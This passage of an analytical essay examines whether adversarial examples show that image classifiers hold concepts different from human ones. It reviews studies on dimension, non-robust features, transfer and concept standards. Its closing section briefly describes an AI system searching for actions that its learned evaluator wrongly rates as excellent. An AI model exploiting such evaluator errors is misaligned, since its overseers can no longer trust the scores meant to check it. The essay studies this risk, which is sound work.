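- The nearest-neighbour estimate compares each image's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours in the sample. In a d-dimensional set, the chance that the second distance is more than μ times the first is μ⁻ᵈ, so the two distances are nearly equal if d is large. With too few samples the method underestimates d.

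The table compares the networks' sets with photographs of the same classes.

| Network and images | Values per image | Participation ratio, network | Participation ratio, photographs | Nearest-neighbour estimate, network | Nearest-neighbour estimate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
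| Standard network, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |
| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

The model CLIP scores how well an image matches a text. As a control, Salvatore and colleagues gave it a meaningless string of letters as the text. The resulting set had practically the same dimension as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

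They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, with a participation ratio of about 250 for the most robust. The search also had to move farther from the starting noise to reach these sets. For a few classes in the most robust networks, where participation ratios were roughly 80 to 300, the search produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks cannot become robust unless the dimension of these sets falls towards that of human concepts.

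### The samples inherit the noise

The measured dimension, given as a participation ratio, mainly describes the noise images from which the search starts. A million images of pure uniform noise with 3,072 values each would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, nearly the same as the 3,060 for the standard network. With 150,528 values per image, pure noise would give about 131,000, again close to the reported figure. In a standard network, the search barely has to change the starting images before the probability exceeds 0.9, and according to the paper's appendix, the resulting images are statistically almost white noise.

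If every search started from the same image, the basic procedure would return the same result each time and the measured dimension would be zero. A suitable control would measure the dimension for several kinds of starting image. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from photographs, but they report only how far the search moved, not the dimension of the results.

This also weakens the test on 18 networks. If the search has to travel farther, less of the original noise remains, and that alone can lower the participation ratio. The fixed threshold of 0.9 also excludes most ordinary photographs from the sets for robust networks. Standard networks often assign ordinary photographs a probability of at least 0.95, but robust ones typically assign only 0.6 to 0.7 to photographs they classify correctly. CLIP's sets also exclude most ordinary photographs, because the threshold is a similarity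 score of 0.6 and matching photographs typically score about 0.3.

*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method that starts from a training image of another class instead of from noise. It searches for the target class only within a random flat slice through that image. If a slice with k dimensions is just large enough for the search to succeed, the estimated dimension of the class's set is n − k. The estimate exceeded 3,000 for every CIFAR-10 class.

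So the high figures do not come only from the starting noise. But this method measures the set's size by the angle it spans when seen from the starting image. A small set can span a large angle if it is very close, just as a coin held near the eye can hide a house. The result may therefore be just another way of saying that every image has adversarial examples nearby, in which case it cannot explain why they are there.

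The two studies also found opposite trends. In Fort's experiments, networks that performed better and were more robust to corrupted images had higher-dimensional sets. The studies used different methods, and resistance to corruption differs from resistance to attack, but the conflict means that lowering the dimension is not yet an established way to make networks robust.

### Dimension is not volume

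Salvatore and colleagues connect dimension to vulnerability with a simplified model. They treat the network's set as an ellipsoid with d dimensions, centred at a random point in the cube. The average squared distance from another random point to this ellipsoid is approximately

(n − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the n − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. The second covers the remaining distance in the other d directions, if the ellipsoid does not reach far enough.

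The formula shows that a set can have high dimension and still be far from most images. A ball of radius 1 has all 3,072 dimensions, but a random point is about 21.6 away from it on average, hardly less than the 22.6 between two random points. A flat set with 3,060 dimensions and very large radii has zero volume, but a random point would be only about 1.4 away from it on average, so it would be close to nearly all images.

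The formula also understates some distances because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. For a full-dimensional ellipsoid with radii between 6 and 30, it gives a squared distance of about 11, while the paper's simulation gives about 50. That is a distance of about 7, much larger than a typical adversarial change. So even in this model, a set that extends in every direction does not explain why networks fail after invisible changes.

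The claim that networks accept exponentially more images than people do is about volume. A more direct test would be to count how many random noise images, generated without any search, the network confidently labels "cat". The paper does not report this count.

Unlike photographs, uniform noise images fill the cube evenly, so the cube theorem applies to them. If each of ten labels covers a tenth of the cube, nearly every noise image lies within a distance of about 1.9 from each label's region. So if a network must choose one of ten classes, all ten could be close to nearly any noise image, whatever concepts the network has learned. But the theorem does not explain why the network is so confident, since the network could assign each class a probability of 10 per cent.

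If the nonsense prompt, a random string, gives the same dimension as "bedroom", the dimension is weak evidence about the model's concept of a bedroom. The individual noise images remain better evidence of divergence.

### The human side of the comparison

The human figures come only from photographs and would be much higher if they included faded and grainy pictures. Suppose photographs of a class have a participation ratio of 10 and each pixel value has a standard deviation of 0.25. Halving the contrast and adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 would raise the participation ratio to about 230.

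Many of these pictures would probably still be recognisable. The human figure could then be close to the 250 that Salvatore and colleagues found for the most robust networks, which they still describe as exponentially misaligned. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to test how noisy a picture can get before people stop recognising it. Standard networks still differ from people when noisy pictures are included, because these networks confidently label images in which people see only static.

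## How much the existence of adversarial examples still says about concepts

If geometry made adversarial examples unavoidable for every network that makes even a few errors, whether finding one was informative would depend on which hypotheses we wanted to tell apart.

### Three hypotheses about a network

A classifier could be related to the human concept of a class in at least three ways:

- Exact match: it gives the human label to every possible input.
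- Rare lapses: it relies on the same features as people, but its answers are wrong on a tiny set of inputs.
- Different features: it relies on features that people do not use, even if its answers usually agree with theirs.

A real network may have rare lapses, different features, or both. We can't tell which from its test accuracy, because it could be almost perfectly accurate on ordinary photographs in any of these cases.

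A single adversarial example shows that a classifier's concept doesn't exactly match the human one, if people still give the altered image its original label. But ordinary test errors had already shown this for every practical image classifier.

The geometric premises affect whether adversarial examples suggest that a network uses different features from people or only that it makes rare errors. If photographs were spread evenly over a unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, an error region covering one millionth of the sphere would lie within 0.13 of 99 per cent of them. A thorough search would then find an adversarial example near almost every photograph, even if the network made only rare errors.

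The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. Here it is the probability of the observation if the different-features hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rare-lapses hypothesis is true. The numbers below are only illustrative. Suppose we start by giving exact match a probability of 10 per cent, and different features and rare lapses 45 per cent each. A search then finds an adversarial example close to a randomly chosen photograph.

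| Do the geometric premises hold? | Chance of this given rare lapses | Chance of this given different features | Likelihood ratio | New probability of different features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 50% |
| No | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9 | 90% |
| Probably not (20% chance that they hold) | 0.28 | 0.92 | 3.3 | 77% |

If the premises hold, the observation rules out exact match and leaves the other two hypotheses equally probable, but if they fail, it strongly favours different features. The table uses 0.90 rather than 1 for different features because a network could rely on an unfamiliar feature that small changes hardly affect, such as the overall colour of the background.

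Photographs do not appear to meet the premises, but whether this restores the concept-divergence argument depends on the figure of 0.10, which nobody has measured. If ordinary training produces lapses close to most photographs for some other reason, the true figure could be near 0.90, and the likelihood ratio would again be about 1.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a task in which training can make a network vulnerable to tiny changes even though a simple robust rule exists. The images are all black or all white, with faint noise on every pixel, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. On a brightness scale from −1 to 1, a linear rule can separate black images from white ones even after an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such images until it reproduced 99.9 per cent of the training labels, including wrong ones.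 Changing each pixel by 0.01 was then enough to flip the network's classification of almost all test images. When training stopped after one pass through the images, the network was robust.

Brightness is the only feature in these images that helps predict the label. The network became vulnerable because it memorised wrong labels, so it would be a mistake to take the existence of adversarial examples as a sign of different features.

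### How close the errors are

We usually know both that a network has adversarial examples and how large a change they require. Ilyas and colleagues measured this size for several CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the share of test images each network classified correctly, with and without an attack of limited l2 length.

| How the network was trained | No attack | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 0.5 |
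|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Training on adversarial examples | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard training on images rebuilt from a robust network's features | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard training on images rebuilt from a standard network's features | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

The standard network misclassified every image after a change of at most 0.5, which averages 2.3 grey levels per value. Geometry does not make this unavoidable. In the earlier estimates for CIFAR-10, there was an error region that took in hardly any more images even when its boundary was extended by almost twice that distance.

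Training on adversarial examples raised the network's error rate on unaltered images from 4.7 to 9.2 per cent but made it far more robust. In the theorems for classifiers that make errors, a higher error rate brings the nearest error closer. The error rate and the number of dimensions therefore cannot explain why the standard network is more fragile.

Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt each image by starting from another, randomly chosen training image and adjusting it until a robust network's last internal layer responded almost as it did to the original. If the original showed a dog, they labelled the result "dog". They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the standard way, without adversarial examples, and it was fairly robust on ordinary test images. When they rebuilt the images using a standard network instead, a network trained on them was not robust.

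All four networks classified the same test images, so the differences in robustness must come from what the networks learned. This alone does not favour the explanation that networks use different features from humans over the explanation that they make rare errors, because a network that used human features and memorised some noise could also fail after tiny changes.

### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

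Ilyas and colleagues argue that much of the vulnerability to adversarial examples comes from patterns that help to classify images correctly. Their definitions cover two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function g that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over all images is 0 and its variance is 1.

- A feature is useful if the average of y · g(x) is above zero, which means that it tends to have the same sign as the correct label.
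- A feature is robustly useful if this average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image.
- A feature is useful but non-robust if it is useful on unaltered images and the attacker can push the average below zero.

A small example shows why a good classifier would use a non-robust feature. Suppose each input is two numbers, which average 1 and 0.1 in class A, and −1 and −0.1 in class B. Within each class, the first number has a standard deviation of 1 and the second 0.05.

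A rule that uses only the first number is right 84 per cent of the time. The most accurate rule checks whether the first number plus 40 times the second is positive, and it is right 98.7 per cent of the time. But under this rule, a typical member of class A needs to move only 0.125 to change the answer, compared with 1 under the less accurate rule. Someone who could perceive only the first number would see almost no difference between the original and the altered input.

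This vulnerability appears in two dimensions, where concentration of measure plays no part. The second number varies so little within each class that a tiny change to it is strong evidence of the other class. Ilyas and colleagues study classes of this type, with bell-curve distributions, and prove that, for a fixed total variance, an attacker gains least when the data vary equally in all directions.

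### Training on images that look mislabelled

To find out whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels all looked wrong. The procedure had four steps:

1. Train a standard network on correctly labelled images.
2. Choose a wrong class for each training image. In one version the choice is random. In the other it follows a fixed rule, so that every bird becomes a "cat" and every cat becomes a "deer".
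3. Change the image slightly to make the network assign it to the chosen class, and give it that label. For CIFAR-10, the l2 length of the change is at most 0.5.
4. Train a new network on these images only, then test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a collection of animal photographs sorted into nine broad groups. The table shows the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test images.

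| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10 per cent of the time. The fixed rule is the more demanding test because everything people can see in the training images points to the wrong answer. A network that learned from the visible animals would call ordinary cats "deer". The new network made this kind of error on only 16.2 per cent of the test images and gave the correct label to 43.7 per cent, so it had learned more from the faint changes than from the animals.

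Two checks support this reading. When a robust network designed the changes for the fixed rule, the new network followed the visible animals on 65.5 per cent of test images and was correct on only 5.8 per cent. On CIFAR-10.1, a more recent set of test images, the network trained with random wrong labels still scored 55 per cent, and the one trained with fixed wrong labels scored 44 per cent.

### Could the result have another cause?

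The random version has a weakness because a new network could learn from faint traces of features that people can also recognise when they are stronger. For example, an attack that pushes an image towards "frog" may make it very slightly greener. The network could learn from this tint because the other visible features have no connection with the random labels.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this explanation with a simple classifier restricted to ten robust features, meaning features that small changes cannot reverse. Trained on the randomly labelled images, it classified 23.5 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, so some of the success in the random version can come from robust features. Trained on the images labelled by the fixed rule, it scored only 6.8 per cent, below chance. The fixed-rule experiment is therefore the better evidence for useful features that people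 do not notice.

Another objection is that the new network merely copies the old one, which learned from correct labels and may pass on what it learned through the changes it produced. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) attribute this objection to Eric Wallace in *Discussion and Author Responses* and accept part of it. The result also holds when the new network has a different design, so the new network cannot simply be copying the old one's weights. If it copies features instead, those features must work on ordinary images, which is what the experiment was meant to show.

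This answer is convincing about the usefulness of such features. It leaves open how much a standard network relies on them to classify an ordinary photograph, because the photograph also contains visible features that point to the correct label.

### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

Nakkiran found a way to make adversarial examples that contain no useful features. An ordinary attack on a network changes an image of a dog until the network answers "plane". Nakkiran's attack adds a condition. Ten other networks, trained on the same task from different random starts, must still answer "dog". In symbols, the attack reduces

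L(f, x, plane) + average of L(fᵢ, x, dog),

where L is the loss of a network on image x for the given label, f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are the ten others.

This attack succeeded on about 99 per cent of images. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with both kinds of attack. In the table, transfer is the share of adversarial examples that made a newly trained network give the same wrong answer.

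| Attack | Transfer | Retrained network gives the correct label | Retrained network follows the fixed wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, l-infinity up to 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, l-infinity up to 8/255 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, l2 up to 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, l2 up to 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's adversarial examples learned the rule people would see in the images, that cats are labelled "deer", and learned almost nothing from the faint changes. These examples exploit what Nakkiran calls bugs, which are peculiarities of one network that do not reflect any pattern in the data.

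The results for ordinary attacks are also less clear-cut than in the original experiment. With l-infinity changes, the retrained network classified images by the visible animals more often than by the hidden patterns. Which one a network relies on more therefore depends on how the attacker made the changes.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing every bug from a network would not make it robust. They also point out that Nakkiran's examples weaken the copying objection. The network under attack gives the new labels to these images too, so if the objection were right, a new network trained on them should be able to copy it, but it does not.

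The exchange shows that the same photograph can have two kinds of adversarial example nearby, those that exploit a bug in the network and those that exploit a useful pattern people cannot see. Proving that an adversarial example exists does not establish which kind it is. In the first case the network may have human features and make rare errors, while in the second it has learned a different feature.

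### What transfer adds

Transfer rates distinguish the two kinds. If each network's errors were unrelated to those of other networks, a new network with 95 per cent accuracy whose errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes would give a particular wrong answer about 0.6 per cent of the time. Nakkiran's bugs transferred at close to this rate, 0.8 and 1.7 per cent, but ordinary adversarial examples transferred at 52.1 and 82.5 per cent. This difference is strong evidence that ordinary attacks exploit something the networks have in common.

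High-dimensional geometry can partly explain why the same small change can fool two networks. The theorem by Fawzi and colleagues implies that if two classifiers rarely disagree, most images have some small change that alters the answers of both. But it does not imply that a change designed for one network will work on another, or that both will give the same wrong answer.

Nakkiran's networks all had the same design and learned from the same images, so what they shared could have been a flaw rather than a useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues compared five different designs and found that those that learned more from the mislabelled images were also fooled more often by the original adversarial examples. Engstrom and colleagues added Nakkiran's non-transferring examples to this comparison and found that they fit the same trend.

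Transfer and the retraining experiments are therefore much stronger evidence for the different-features hypothesis than the existence of adversarial examples alone. Even if we accepted the geometric premises, this evidence could move the illustrative calculation from even odds to strongly favouring different features, because those premises predict nearby errors but not patterns from which a new network can learn to recognise ordinary cats.

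### What it takes to share a concept

Whether different features amount to a different concept depends on what sharing a concept requires. If it requires agreement on every possible input, the strictest standard, then one genuine adversarial example shows that a network lacks the human concept. But this standard also implies that two people rarely share a concept, since they disagree about blurred photographs and borderline cases.

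A weaker standard requires agreement only on inputs that occur in practice. Accurate classifiers come close to meeting it, and adversarial examples hardly count against them because such images almost never occur by chance. Freiesleben notes that training for accuracy determines the best answer only for inputs that can occur under the data distribution. Some attacks use inputs outside that distribution, where the network has to extrapolate.

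This standard is too easy to meet. Freiesleben mentions a network that learned to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If every wolf photograph had snow and no husky photograph did, the network would agree with people on all of them without having learned anything about wolves. Freiesleben distinguishes extensional definitions of a concept, which list the things it applies to, from intensional ones, which give the properties a thing must have. The network would match the extensional definition of "wolf" on these photographs but not the intensional one, because a wolf doesn't have to be in front of snow.

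A third standard is that the network must rank features by importance as people do. Freiesleben argues that a panda's shape should outweigh its texture, even if the texture looks "very gibbonish" to a classifier. He also requires that features play the right causal role. People with more pets may be more likely to repay their loans, but buying a bird does not make anyone more creditworthy, so a lending model that changes its decision after such a purchase is treating a correlate of repayment as a cause.

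This standard seems the most useful of the three because it allows mistakes but rules out the snow detector. It also gives adversarial examples a clear role. The altered panda has the shape of a panda and perhaps a faint pattern typical of gibbons, and GoogLeNet's answer depended on the pattern.

A defender of the geometric reply could object that an attack is an unfair test of how important shape is to a network. An attack combines thousands of tiny changes, chosen so that their effects add up, and these might outweigh shape even in a network that puts shape first in every naturally occurring conflict. A fairer test uses images in which shape and texture conflict and both are easy to see, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly go by the outline. Freiesleben cites research in which networks were more likely to go by texture, and to use local details of shape more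 than the overall outline. This evidence does not depend on tiny changes, so the geometric reply does not affect it.

### Are more human-like networks more robust?

If adversarial examples mainly reflected a lack of human concepts, networks that resemble human vision more closely should be harder to fool. Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested this on 144 image classifiers in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, published in January 2026. They scored each network on 105 benchmarks of three types. Neural benchmarks compare the network's internal activity with recordings from the visual cortex, behavioural ones compare its answers with people's, and engineering ones measure its accuracy on distorted or unusual images.

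They then attacked the networks with AutoAttack. The table shows what share of the variation in robust accuracy each type's average score accounts for.

| Average score | Changes up to 0.25/255 | Changes up to 0.5/255 | Changes up to 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

None of the relationships was statistically significant for changes of up to 1/255. The study did not test stronger attacks, although the usual limit for CIFAR-10 is eight times larger. Within the range tested, how closely a network resembles human vision on average is a very poor predictor of how easily an attacker can fool it.

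Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better. More robust networks tended to respond to texture in a way more like the visual cortex, and to rely on shape when shape and texture conflicted. At the smallest attack size, they were also more likely to have trouble, as people do, with objects whose shapes had been scrambled. These results fit Freiesleben's standard because they concern the importance of particular features rather than overall resemblance.

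The correlations are modest, apparently no stronger than about 0.4 in either direction. There are 315 of them, covering 105 benchmarks at three attack sizes, and if the 144 networks were unrelated, the largest would be about 0.25 by chance alone. The strongest correlations are therefore probably real, but many of the networks are variants of the same few designs, which makes chance patterns more likely. Hoak and colleagues also found that robust networks form a tight group with similar benchmark scores. Some of the 144 networks had been trained on adversarial examples, and this shared training could explain both their robustness and their similarity.

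### Useful patterns that people do not know

A network that uses different features from people can still be right about the world. Many birds see colours that people cannot, and two birds that look identical to us may look quite different to them. A classifier that used those colours would have a different concept of the species from ours, and possibly a more accurate one.

Freiesleben suspects that there are many more useful predictive concepts than the ones people use. He cites Buckner's suggestion that the unused ones could shed light on natural kinds, which are categories, such as the chemical elements, that exist independently of human purposes. On this view, adversarial examples could be evidence of knowledge that we lack.

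But a pattern can help predict something without being a property of it. The pattern may be an artefact, a regular by-product of how an instrument or a network processes its input. For example, the horn of a passing train seems to drop in pitch, although the horn does not change. The drop carries information about the train's speed, but someone who did not know its cause would wrongly conclude that the horn had changed.

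The retraining experiments show that hidden patterns are useful, but not whether they are artefacts. If very different learning methods all find the same pattern, it is more likely to belong to the images themselves. The transfer between five designs is only weak evidence of this, since similar training methods could produce the same artefact in all five.

This difference matters for the concept-divergence argument. If a network detects a real property of cats that people cannot see, it has an additional concept and may have ours as well. If it reacts to an artefact of its own processing, it has a useful shortcut that may stop working when the images or the network change. In both cases, it is wrong by human standards when the faint pattern outweighs a clearly visible cat.

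### Errors that only a search will find

Some researchers care about adversarial examples for a reason that does not depend on concepts. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that a function can be right almost always on natural inputs and still be unsafe as the target of an enormous search. In its example, an AI system uses a learned function to judge whether an action looks good. If the system searches a vast number of actions for the highest score, it may find one that the function wrongly rates as excellent.

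A deliberate search can find errors that ordinary use would almost never reveal. Suppose a classifier errs on one input in 10²⁰, the lower estimate for one of the networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained on two spheres. If it received a billion random inputs a day for a century, the chance of at least one error would be about 1 in 3 million. A search that uses the network's own calculations to move towards an error may need only a few hundred steps.

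This argument holds even if the geometric reply is entirely correct. The essay suggests that non-robust features and high-dimensional geometry explain most adversarial examples, and that better methods may be able to remove them. But its warning about searches applies to any network that still makes these errors. A network might have the human concept by any reasonable standard and make only rare errors that never matter in ordinary use, yet an optimiser could still find and exploit them.

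Robustness to small changes would not show that a network has learned a concept either. Engineers can train a network to resist changes of up to 8/255 of the full range in each pixel value because they can assume that such changes rarely alter the correct label. A search over all possible images or actions isn't limited to small changes, and nobody has correct labels for most of what it might find.

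The concept-divergence argument is about what a network has learned, whereas this argument is about how people can safely use it, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. The robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested resisted small attacks but still disagreed with people about many images. People have human concepts, yet Gaziv and colleagues could make most viewers see a different animal in a photograph by searching for the right change to it.
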